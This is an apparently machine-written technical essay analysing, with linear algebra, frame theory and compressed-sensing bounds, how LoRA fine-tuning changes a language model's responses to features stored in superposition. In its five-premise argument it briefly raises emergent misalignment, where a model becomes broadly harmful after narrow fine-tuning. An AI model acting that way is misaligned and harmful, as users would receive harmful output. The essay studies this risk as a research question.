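# Low-rank fine-tuning and its side effects on features stored in superposition

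## Features in superposition and low-rank weight updates

Low-rank fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further, using fewer computing resources than adjusting all of its weights. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. This correction responds to only a few directions of its input. Language models also appear to represent far more properties of a text than they have dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis is that they do this by letting the representations overlap. If the representations overlap, a correction meant for one property could also affect others.

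In a short LessWrong post, the user nielsrolf asked whether someone who believes in superposition should be more or less surprised that LoRA, the usual method of low-rank fine-tuning, works. A model with d dimensions holds many more than d features, but LoRA changes only r directions, with r much smaller than d. This seems likely to cause "a lot of unwanted correlation" between features, yet networks also seem to cope well with this kind of noise. The post seems to have received no replies. A model whose unrelated features move together might also pick up unrelated behaviour from narrow training, a possibility the post does not discuss.

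### Features as directions

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, and recomputes that list at every layer. These lists are its activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as the numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Geometrically, each list is an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

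A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is a question or that it is about dogs. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* without firmly committing to any. They treated each feature as a direction in activation space, with the feature more strongly present the further the activation extends along that direction. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

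This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits it into two claims: that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a single linear measurement can recover each feature from the sum. A model could satisfy the first claim without satisfying the second.

At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions. A model that stores more than d features must therefore use directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

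### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows why superposition works and how it fails. When Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions, it represented them as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, each 72 degrees from the next. Suppose each arrow has length one, and the model reads a feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's arrow.

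| Feature | Angle of its arrow | Reading when only feature 1 is active | Reading when features 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the correct reading is much larger than the others, and a threshold slightly above 0.31 would set all the false readings to zero. The trained network does something similar by learning a small negative offset, applying a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), and lengthening its arrows to compensate. This nonlinear step is essential because, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes, a purely linear network can represent no more features than it has dimensions.

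When features 1 and 3 are both active, the scheme fails because the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs and two or more on only about 2%.

The general case has the same form. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and fᵢ is its direction, with length one, the activation is

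h = Σ aᵢfᵢ

and reading feature i along its own direction gives

fᵢ · h = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ), with the sum running over every other feature j.

The first term is the true signal, and the rest is interference from other features whose directions overlap with fᵢ. The interference is zero when the other features are inactive. If each feature is independently active with a small probability p, any given pair is active together with probability p², which is much smaller than p.

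Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, express interference this way and build a theory of fine-tuning damage on it. They argue that narrow training data makes a task's features active together often rather than rarely, and that training then merges directions that pretraining had kept nearly perpendicular. Their derivation relies on an idealised weight matrix in which every feature has its own row. Real weight matrices don't have this structure, so the theory needs experimental support.

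The pentagon is misleading in two ways. First, its overlaps are far larger than those in a high-dimensional model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) finds that when a model packs many vectors into a space, their squared overlaps are inversely proportional to the dimension of the space. At 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap would be about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 and 0.81 in the pentagon.

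Second, a model can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. Garg and colleagues give each feature a separate probe direction for reading and show that two features with overlapping storage directions can still be read perfectly if each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. A model cannot arrange this for every pair once features outnumber dimensions, but overlap between storage directions alone is still an unreliable guide to how much two features interfere.

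Some overlap is an incidental by-product of superposition, where unrelated features overlap because the space is crowded. Features that are related in meaning or occur together in the training data can also overlap because the model learns to represent them similarly. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence of this learned overlap among a set of features that it checks against human ratings. It also describes an argument from the 1980s that such overlap is useful because what a network learns about one thing carries over to similar things. Learned overlap is not a by-product of superposition, so if fine-tuning on one topic changes behaviour on a related one, learned overlap could be the cause even in a model with dimensions to spare.

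### How good the evidence for superposition is

Liu and colleagues give the simplest argument for superposition, which is that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a hidden space of at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in all of them, with overlaps of roughly the size their toy model predicts. *Representational Capacity* (2026) instead cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers have extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions.

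Those millions come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network, trained to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat these directions as estimates of the model's features. But they choose the dictionary's size in advance, so a million entries don't establish that the model has a million features, and a good reconstruction doesn't establish that the entries are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. On real models, SAEs with some components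 held at or near random values scored almost as well as normal ones on an automated test of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat more reassuring. It trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points, and on average a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. The features that failed to reappear had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they spanned much the same region of the activation space in each run. SAE features are therefore usable estimates, but a single rare one is weak evidence.

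The case for superposition does not depend on SAEs, since the vocabulary argument does not use them. The number of features in a model and their exact directions remain uncertain, and both matter for measuring how an update affected those features.

### What a low-rank update changes

A weight matrix W takes an activation x and produces Wx, the input to some later step. In full fine-tuning, every entry of every matrix may change. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

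W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

For an input of d numbers, A has r rows of length d, and each row gives one measurement of the input. B has r columns, each an output direction. The update weights these directions by the r measurements and adds the result to the output of W₀. The rank r is the number of independent directions in the update, and the constant α sets the update's strength. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

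Full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A rank-8 update trains 32,768 entries in each of A and B, 65,536 in total, or about 0.39% as many.

A rank-r update can affect more than r features, although nielsrolf's post treats r directions as r features. An input that is perpendicular to all eight rows of A gets exactly the response it got before. A feature is unaffected only if its direction is perpendicular to all eight, and in a crowded space few directions will be. In the pentagon, an update that responds to the direction of feature 1 also responds to feature 2 at 31% of the strength. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) emphasises that LoRA alters every position in the matrix, even though the alterations stay within an r-dimensional subspace.

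That confinement holds for a single matrix, but developers usually adapt many. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584 dimensions and 42 layers, and compared the model's activations with and without them. Even at rank 4, the difference varied along every dimension, and its average size grew from about 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. The paper writes this difference as BAx, but that formula describes a single adapted matrix. By layer 38, the difference also includes the effects of earlier changes passing through the intervening layers, so this spread is expected. The effect of a rank-4 adapter on the model therefore need not be confined to four dimensions.

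LoRA works despite this. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues got an average of 87.2 from the small model RoBERTa-base by training 0.3 million parameters, against 86.4 from full fine-tuning of all 125 million. For GPT-3, whose weight matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288, they report that an update of rank one or two can be enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* suggests this is because fine-tuning datasets are small and narrow compared with the pretraining data, so the update has comparatively little information to hold.

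That explains why a low-rank update can capture what the new task requires, but not what else the update does. A score on the target task cannot show this either, because a model could improve on GLUE while its responses to thousands of other features shifted. Such a shift is a disturbance, meaning a change in the model's response to a feature that the update was not meant to alter.

### The argument in five premises

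The worry behind nielsrolf's question becomes testable once its steps are separate.

1. A low-rank update changes the response to many features. This is a claim about geometry, and linear algebra can largely decide it.
2. The changes are large enough to matter. The relevant comparison is with the interference that the model already tolerates and filters out.
3. Training does not avoid them. Gradient descent chooses the r directions, and it might choose ones that do little harm elsewhere.
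4. They cause broad changes in behaviour. The most alarming candidate is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data.
5. Low rank makes this worse.

The first four claims form a chain, so the argument fails if any one of them is false. Someone could accept the first and still reject the second, arguing that overlaps of 0.016 fall below the thresholds that already protect the model from its own interference. The fourth could still be false even if the first three are true, if the broad changes come from learned overlap.

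The fifth compares low-rank with full fine-tuning, and it does not follow from the other four. A full-rank update can change the response to every feature in the model, so by a simple count low rank looks safer. Low rank would be worse only if having too few directions kept training from shaping the update around the features it should leave alone. People have asked nielsrolf about a version of this idea, in which a small rank forces a model towards more general solutions and so produces emergent misalignment. The sceptical reply was that rank is one training setting among many and has little bearing on high-level behaviour, apart from its effect on how well the model fits its data.

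## How many features a low-rank update must change

Researchers often treat the first premise as obvious. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) says that when feature directions are not perpendicular, interventions on one feature "inevitably spill over to others". *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim, citing steering experiments in which pushing a model's activations along the direction for one concept also shifts other concepts. Neither paper counts the features that a weight update affects. For a single weight matrix, both this count and the total size of the changes can be derived with linear algebra. The two derivations below use only standard facts and do not come from a published source.

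### Changed at all, or changed enough to matter

ΔW denotes the whole update, which for LoRA is (α/r)BA. When only feature i is active, at strength one, the activation is fᵢ, and the update changes the matrix's output from W₀fᵢ to W₀fᵢ + ΔWfᵢ. The response to the feature changes if ΔWfᵢ ≠ 0, and ‖ΔWfᵢ‖ measures the size of the change. This calculation uses only the direction along which the model stores the feature, because the matrix receives the stored activation as its input.

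Whether a change matters depends on the later steps of the computation, and the final step is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues describe a model's output as a division of activation space into regions, one for each token. The model predicts the token whose region contains the activation, so a disturbance changes the top prediction only if it moves the activation into another region. Suppose the correct token's score is 5 higher than the next-highest score. A disturbance that reduces the difference to 4.9 changes the probabilities slightly but not the prediction. An update could therefore change the response to every feature in a model without changing any top prediction.

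### The counting argument

A rank-r update leaves a feature unchanged only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all r of the update's input directions. The directions that meet this condition form the update's null space, which has dimension d − r.

Suppose that any d of the model's N features are linearly independent, meaning that none of the d is a weighted sum of the others. A subspace of dimension d − r cannot contain more than d − r independent directions, so at most d − r features fit inside the null space. The update changes all the rest:

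number of features changed ≥ N − (d − r) = N − d + r

If a model has d = 4,096 dimensions and, for illustration, N = 65,536 features (sixteen per dimension), a rank-1 update must change at least 65,536 − 4,096 + 1 = 61,441 features, or about 94% of them. A rank-8 update must change at least 61,448.

A rank-one update reaches the minimum only if its null space happens to contain 4,095 feature directions. If the null space contains no feature directions, the update changes all 65,536 features. In the pentagon from the previous section, the formula gives a minimum of 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 changed features. A rank-one update that responds only to the direction perpendicular to feature 1 leaves feature 1 unchanged and changes the other four. If that direction tilts slightly, all five change.

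A set of vectors in d-dimensional space is "full spark" when any d of them are linearly independent. *Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) notes that a matrix of independent, continuous random entries has this property with probability one. It also proves that checking a given matrix for the property is computationally hard, so a researcher would have no efficient general test even with an exact list of a model's feature directions.

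The vectors in a full spark set can be independent and still be very close to dependent. Similarly, a feature can lie outside the null space of an update by only a tiny angle. The count of changed features includes that feature, even though its response may have changed by less than the computer's rounding error.

### Where the count fails

Training can arrange features in ways that break the independence assumption. Over a wide range of sparsity, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored features in antipodal pairs. The two features in a pair pointed in opposite directions along one line, and each line was perpendicular to all the others. In 4,096 dimensions, this arrangement would hold 8,192 features. A rank-one update that responds to a single line would change the two features on it and leave the other 8,190 unchanged. The formula, which would give a minimum of 4,097 changes, does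 not apply because a feature and its opposite are not independent.

Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. The features for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and those for heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to that plane. An update that responds only to this axis has no effect on the rock, paper and scissors features, even though the space holds more features than dimensions.

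They prove that this separation holds for all toy models that use all their capacity. The features of such a model fall into groups, each in its own subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular to one another. An update that responds only to directions within one subspace cannot affect the features in the others. Across 3,200 training runs, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the toy models used almost all their capacity. However, the separation was less clean when features were very rarely active, which is the condition that favours superposition. Nobody has measured whether the features of a language model separate this way.

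The number of unrelated features that a low-rank update must change depends on whether those features span the space. If they do not, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and an update that responds only to that direction changes none of them. If they do span the space, a rank-r update must change at least r of them, and this guaranteed minimum can rise to roughly N − d + r depending on how the features are arranged.

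Some evidence on spanning comes from research on merging adapters, which means adding LoRA updates for different tasks to the same model. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) examined whether one task's adapter could give zero response to another task's activations. It stacked activations from randomly chosen samples into a matrix and found that the matrix typically had full rank, in which case no nonzero adapter can give zero response to all of them. The matrix contained whole activations, not single features, but if every activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, then the features must span the space whenever the activations do.

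A low-rank update is therefore unlikely to avoid interference completely in real models. But activations can have full rank while extending only slightly in some directions, and an update confined to those directions would disturb them very little. Since the paper cannot remove the interference, it tries to minimise it.

### Full-rank updates change every feature

Higher-rank updates must also change most of the 65,536 features in the example. A square update of full rank changes all of them, whether or not they are independent, because it gives a non-zero response to every non-zero input. The minimum number of features changed rises only from 61,441 at rank one to 65,536 at full rank.

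Even this small difference means less than it seems to. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) reviews fine-tuning experiments on the language model BERT and concludes that full fine-tuning is highly compressible, meaning that a low-rank matrix can reproduce most of its effect. If a rank-8 matrix approximated a full-rank update almost perfectly, the two would have nearly the same effect on the model, yet their minimum counts would differ by 4,088 features. A useful comparison of the methods must therefore account for the size of the changes.

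### Why the total depends on norm and not on rank

One measure of size is the sum of ‖ΔWfᵢ‖² over all features. It has a simple value if the features cover the space evenly, which frame theory makes precise. As Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define it, a set of vectors is a tight frame if

Σ fᵢfᵢᵀ = cI

for some positive number c, where I is the identity matrix. Equivalently, for every vector x,

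Σ (x · fᵢ)² = c‖x‖²

In a tight frame, every direction has the same total squared overlap, c, with the features. When the N features have length one, c equals N/d. The pentagon is a tight frame with c = 5/2, and the squares of its five readings add up to 2.5 when only feature 1 is active.

To apply this to an update, take one row w of ΔW. The corresponding entry of ΔWfᵢ is w · fᵢ, so the squares of that entry, added up over all features, come to (N/d)‖w‖². Adding up the rows gives the energy identity:

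Σ ‖ΔWfᵢ‖² = (N/d)‖ΔW‖²_F

Here ‖ΔW‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The rank does not appear in the formula.

Rank and norm are separate properties of an update. Doubling every entry of an update doubles its norm and quadruples the total squared change, but leaves its rank unchanged. To show what rank affects, the table lists the squared changes ‖ΔWfᵢ‖² for three updates to the pentagon, all with norm one.

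| Feature | Rank one, responding along feature 1 | Rank one, responding perpendicular to feature 1 | Rank two, responding equally in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

At a fixed norm, the update can shift the squared change from one feature to another but cannot reduce the total. This also holds for the antipodal pairs, even though the count does not. A rank-one update along one line splits the total equally between the two features on that line and leaves the other 8,190 unchanged.

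A rank-one update also writes to only one output direction, so its changes to different features are all parallel and differ only in size and sign. In this exact sense, among others, low rank produces the "unwanted correlation" that nielsrolf's post described. If two active features each receive a change of size 1 along the same output direction, the combined change has size 2 or 0, depending on whether the signs match. If the changes are perpendicular, as a higher-rank update allows, the combined change has size 1.41. When the signs are random, the average squared size is 2 in both cases.

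Low-rank updates could still do less damage if they had smaller norms, but the norm depends on the learning rate, the length of training, the constant α and weight decay, which continually shrinks the trained parameters. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* points out that weight decay on A and B pushes LoRA towards updates with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The Frobenius norm can never exceed the nuclear norm, so keeping the nuclear norm small limits the total disturbance at any rank.

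Prasanth K's adapters for Gemma-2-9B give a rough illustration. At layer 38, the average size of the change in activations was 321 at rank 4, 345 at rank 8, 321 at rank 16 and 331 at rank 32, so an eightfold increase in rank went with an increase of about 3%. At layer 5 the increase was proportionally larger, from 18 to 22. These figures describe activations, not the norms of the weight updates. Prasanth K held α/r constant, trained one adapter per rank, and trained them lightly enough that their answers to test prompts were identical to the original model's.

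### How close real features come to a tight frame

The identity requires an even spread of features, but the total squared change is still bounded when the spread is uneven. For any set of vectors that spans the space, Alexeev and colleagues define two frame bounds, the lowest and highest total squared overlap between the vectors and any direction of length one. Applying these bounds to each row of ΔW, as before, shows that the total squared change lies between the lower bound times ‖ΔW‖²_F and the upper bound times ‖ΔW‖²_F. In the example with the coin and the hand game, the bounds are 1.5 and 2, so an update of norm one produces a total of 1.5 if it responds within the plane of the hand game and 2 if it responds along the coin axis.

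Even features with random directions would be spread fairly evenly. For 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, standard results on random matrices give frame bounds near 9 and 25, compared with 16 for a tight frame. An update could then reduce the total by at most a little under half, by responding to the least crowded directions.

The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured in real models are compatible with a fairly even spread. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/d, which is about the minimum for unit vectors that far outnumber the d dimensions, and only a tight frame reaches that minimum. However, these vectors represent output tokens, and features inside the model may be less evenly spread.

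The count and the identity can both apply to the same set of features. *Toric Symplectic Geometry and Full Spark Frames* (2021) proves that a random frame of complex vectors with fixed vector lengths and frame bounds is full spark with probability one. This includes tight frames of unit vectors. A model could therefore have features spread so evenly that the identity holds exactly, without any extra linear dependence that would let an update change fewer of them.

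### The smallest update that changes one feature

Suppose a developer wants the matrix to write an extra output δv whenever feature 1 is active, where v is an output direction of length one and δ is the size of the change. The update must satisfy ΔWf₁ = δv. The one with the smallest norm is

ΔW = δvf₁ᵀ

which has rank one and norm δ. No update of smaller norm could work, because a matrix cannot stretch a vector of length one beyond the matrix's own Frobenius norm.

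This update responds to every other feature j by writing δ(f₁ · fⱼ)v, the intended output scaled by the overlap between the two features. If the features form a tight frame, the squared changes add up to (N/d)δ². The intended change to feature 1 accounts for δ² of this, so the squared disturbance of all the other features totals

(N/d − 1)δ²

With sixteen features per dimension, that is 15δ².

Increasing the rank cannot lower this figure. Any update with the same effect on feature 1 has a norm of at least δ, so in a tight frame it disturbs the other features by at least 15δ² in total. An update can avoid disturbing some of them only by disturbing others more.

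For this particular update, the total does not depend on tightness. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, which measures the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. For features of length one it is

D₁ = 1 / Σ (f₁ · fⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature 1. The disturbance of the other features is then exactly (1/D₁ − 1)δ². A feature with a dimension of its own has D₁ = 1 and causes no disturbance. In an antipodal pair, D₁ is 1/2 and the disturbance is δ², all of it falling on the opposite feature. In the pentagon, D₁ is 2/5 and the disturbance is 1.5δ².

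An uneven arrangement gives some features more room than others, but the average of 1/D over all features is never less than N/d, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With 65,536 unit-length features in 4,096 dimensions, the average disturbance from such single-feature updates is at least 15δ², however training arranges the features. For random directions it would be about 16δ².

The unintended squared change totals fifteen times the intended one, but it is spread across 65,535 features, very few of which are active on any one input. The second premise concerns whether each feature's share is large enough to matter.

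### What the linear calculation leaves out

Both the count and the identity give every feature equal weight, regardless of how often it is active. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies in text follow a power law with an exponent close to one, so the second most common token appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. If the 65,536 features in the example followed the same law, the most common 4,095 would account for about 76% of feature occurrences. An update whose null space contained exactly those features would change the other 61,441 but affect only about 24% of feature occurrences.

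The energy identity also fails when features are weighted by frequency, because the total then depends on which directions the update responds to as well as on its norm. The feature vectors may also vary with frequency. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, common features had longer vectors and smaller overlaps than rare ones. The same update norm could therefore do more or less harm depending on whether the update mostly affects common or rare features.

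Nonlinear steps can erase a change or amplify it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate erasure with 50 features, six of them active, in 25 dimensions. Despite interference, the readings stay below a threshold of 6/7 for every inactive feature and above it for every active one, so a ReLU can separate them exactly. A small disturbance from an update would disappear in the same way if every reading stayed on the correct side of the threshold. If a reading was already close to the threshold, an equally small disturbance could switch the feature on or off.

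Developers also adapt many matrices at once, and the effects combine. Suppose an activation passes through W₁ and then W₂, with no nonlinear step between them, and each matrix receives an update of rank r. The change to the product is

W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁)

which can have rank 2r. With more layers the limit keeps rising, and nonlinear steps remove it, since the overall change is then no longer a fixed matrix. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove how far this can go for fully connected networks. Under a mild assumption, LoRA can turn a network into any smaller target network if its rank is at least the width of the original times the ratio of the target's depth to the original's. A network with 32 layers of width 4,096 could thus reproduce any smaller four-layer network with updates of rank 512, an eighth of full rank.

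It is less clear how far the combined effect of real adapters exceeds rank r. Prasanth K found variation along every dimension at rank 4, but this does not show that the effect has high rank, because a change along a single direction with no zero entries also varies in every coordinate.

Lying in the null space of one adapter therefore does little to protect a feature across the whole model. The feature would have to lie in the null space of every adapter to avoid a direct change. Even then, its effect on the output could change, because later layers combine it with other features whose activations the adapters have altered.

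## How large the changes are, by the bounds of compressed sensing

In the running example of 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest update that changes the response to feature 1, ΔW = δvf₁ᵀ, disturbs the others by a squared total of 15δ². What matters for the second premise is the combined effect of the few features that are active on one input. If feature 1 is inactive and some others are active with strengths aⱼ, the update writes

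ΔWh = δ(f₁ · h)v = δ[Σ aⱼ(f₁ · fⱼ)]v

The sum in brackets, called the "leak" below, is the interference in the reading of feature 1. When feature 1 is absent, the update fires exactly as strongly as the leak makes the feature appear. A leak of 0.15 makes the update produce 15% of its intended effect on an input where it should have none.

### Sparse vectors from few measurements

Compressed sensing recovers a long vector whose entries are almost all zero from far fewer measurements than it has entries. In superposition, the long vector is a, which holds the strengths of all N features and has at most k nonzero entries. The measurements are the d entries of the activation h = Fa, where F is the d × N matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Infinitely many vectors fit the same measurements, but usually only one of them is sparse. The classical method, basis pursuit, picks the fitting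 vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

With a suitable F, this search recovers every k-sparse vector exactly if d is at least a constant times k log(N/k). If 100 of the 65,536 features are active, k ln(N/k) is about 650. Ignoring the constant, 4,096 dimensions look ample, so the overlaps between features need not cause any recovery errors.

Elhage and colleagues likened superposition to compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse vector by searching for one that fits the measurements. A layer of a language model instead multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function. A LoRA update is simpler still, since it multiplies the activation by A and then by B, with no nonlinear function in between to filter the measurements.

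Garg and colleagues showed that if one fixed linear map must read every feature to within a set error, for every possible set of k active features, the required number of dimensions grows roughly as k² instead of k. On the order of k² log N dimensions are enough, and on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k) are necessary. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading does not improve the order of growth.

For a weight update, the number of features a model stores therefore matters much less than the number active at once, because N appears only inside a logarithm. The lower bound covers every choice of linear reading, including the input directions of an update. However, it proves only that some feature must receive a large leak from some set of others, so a developer who wants to change one particular feature might still find a direction with little leakage.

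### What coherence guarantees

The upper bound of Garg and colleagues rests on coherence, the largest overlap between any two features:

μ = max |fᵢ · fⱼ|, over all pairs with i ≠ j

If k other features are active with strengths of at most 1, each adds at most μ to the leak, so the leak is at most kμ. The Welch bound limits how small μ can be:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the largest overlap between any two features is at least about 1/√d when features far outnumber dimensions. Only an equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs overlap equally, reaches the minimum, which is 0.0151 in the example.

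With 100 other features active, kμ is then at least 1.51, even for the best conceivable arrangement. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be useful, since it allows a leak larger than the intended effect. It keeps the leak below half the intended effect only if at most 33 other features are active.

Random directions do worse, because coherence depends only on the pair that overlaps most, out of two billion. The bound that Garg and colleagues use for random matrices gives a μ of about 0.10 here, which covers only four active features. To cover every set of 100 active features, their construction would need about 1.8 million dimensions, although 65,536 would give each feature its own dimension. The theorem describes growth at very large sizes and is of little use at the size of a real layer.

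Real features also don't necessarily come close to the Welch bound. *Superposition Without Interference?* fine-tuned SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, and the feature directions moved closer to perpendicular only when the training penalised overlap.

### What restricted isometry guarantees

*DB-KSVD* (2025), a paper on decomposing activations, describes coherence as a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the worst pair. The restricted isometry property concerns whole sets of features instead. The restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

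(1 − δₖ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Fa‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖a‖²

holds for every vector a with at most k nonzero entries. (The subscript distinguishes it from δ, the size of the intended change.) If δₖ is small, any k features behave almost as though they were perpendicular.

This gives a bound on the leak in a few lines. Let u = Σ aⱼfⱼ be the activation produced by k features other than feature 1, and scale their strengths so that ‖a‖ = 1. Both f₁ + u and f₁ − u combine at most k + 1 features, with strengths whose squares add up to 2. Therefore

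‖f₁ + u‖² ≤ 2(1 + δₖ₊₁) and ‖f₁ − u‖² ≥ 2(1 − δₖ₊₁)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4(f₁ · u) on the left and at most 4δₖ₊₁ on the right, so f₁ · u ≤ δₖ₊₁. Replacing u by −u gives the same limit on the negative side. Undoing the scaling gives

|leak| ≤ δₖ₊₁‖a‖

With 100 features at unit strength, ‖a‖ is 10, so the leak is at most 10δ₁₀₁. If the directions are random, standard results on random matrices show that even a typical set of 101 features stretches some squared lengths by about 34%. Since δ₁₀₁ must also cover the worst set, it is at least about 0.34. The bound on the leak is therefore at least about 3.4, so it doesn't rule out a leak more than three times as strong as any one feature.

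The derivation also shows why linear reading needs more dimensions than basis pursuit. Basis pursuit is certain to succeed when δ₂ₖ is below a fixed number, √2 − 1 in one standard version of the theorem. A linear reading with a leak below one half needs δₖ₊₁ below 1/(2√k), which shrinks as more features become active. Meeting that bound takes roughly k times as many dimensions.

Better proofs would not make the worst case small. Among 65,535 random directions, the 100 that overlap most with feature 1 would produce a leak of about 5 if they were all active at once. An update meant for feature 1 would then apply at about five times its intended strength, even though feature 1 is absent.

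### The leak on a typical input

Such a set is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. If the active features have random signs, some leaks cancel, and the average squared leak is the sum of the squared overlaps. For evenly spread features, the mean squared overlap is 15/65,535, the square of the Welch bound. With k = 100 active features, the average squared leak is 0.023, so a typical leak is about 0.15. This is a tenth of the coherence limit because it grows with √k instead of k.

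Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this cancellation into a guarantee. For random directions and a set of k active features chosen without regard to them, all N readings fall within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − q if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/q)

With 100 active features and q = 1%, the formula gives an ε of 0.89. This bound is weak, but it applies to the largest error among 65,536 readings, and most of the errors are far smaller. The formula guarantees an error below one half for up to 31 active features, compared with four under the worst-case bound for random directions.

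The result does not depend entirely on randomness. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) studies a method that projects the measurements onto every direction once and keeps the readings above a threshold, much as a layer of neurons would. Earlier guarantees for this method stopped at about √d active features, or 64 in the example. The paper proves that, for certain highly regular sets of directions, the method works for most sparse signals with up to about d/log d active features, which is nearly 500 before a constant factor. The guarantee requires the active features to have similar strengths, because a few very strong features can hide the rest. Those strong features are also the ones that would make an update misfire most.

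### What a threshold removes

The table shows how well a ReLU with a negative bias filters out leaks in the example if it removes every reading below 0.5. The calculations assume evenly spread features, unit strengths and random signs, and the last column also assumes that the leaks are normally distributed.

| Active features | Typical leak | Inactive features read as active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
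| 50 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 31 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 640 |

The threshold removes almost everything up to about 50 active features and then fails quickly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that the bias that removes false readings also shrinks the true ones. It also gives an extreme example of the benefit. When two rarely active features form an antipodal pair, a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while any linear reading misses at least half. This is compatible with Garg and colleagues' finding that a ReLU does not help, because they require correct readings on every set of active features, including the rare sets in which both features in the pair are active.

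What does an update add to this? Suppose v is the direction of some feature that a later step reads with the same threshold, and that 100 features are active there too. The reading along v already contains interference of about 0.15, and the update adds a leak of about 0.15δ. Vompa notes that independent interference and noise combine through their squares, so heavy interference leaves less room for anything else. If the two are independent here:

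- At δ = 0.1, the total rises from 0.151 to 0.152, and the later feature is falsely active about 6% more often.
- At δ = 1, the total rises to 0.21, and false activations go from about one input in 2,100 to one in 100.

With ten active features, even the full-strength update would almost never cause a false activation. So the second premise is false for small updates on sparse inputs, but becomes true as the update or the number of active features grows.

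### When leaks add up

The figure of 0.15 depends on leaks having random signs. If 100 active features each overlapped with feature 1 by +0.02, the leak would be 2, although no single overlap would stand out from the usual 0.015. Bajwa and colleagues define a second measure, average coherence, that detects this by averaging the signed overlaps before taking the absolute value. Learned overlap could easily produce this pattern, because features that overlap may also be active together. An update to one of them would then disturb the features it overlaps with far more than the rest of the model.

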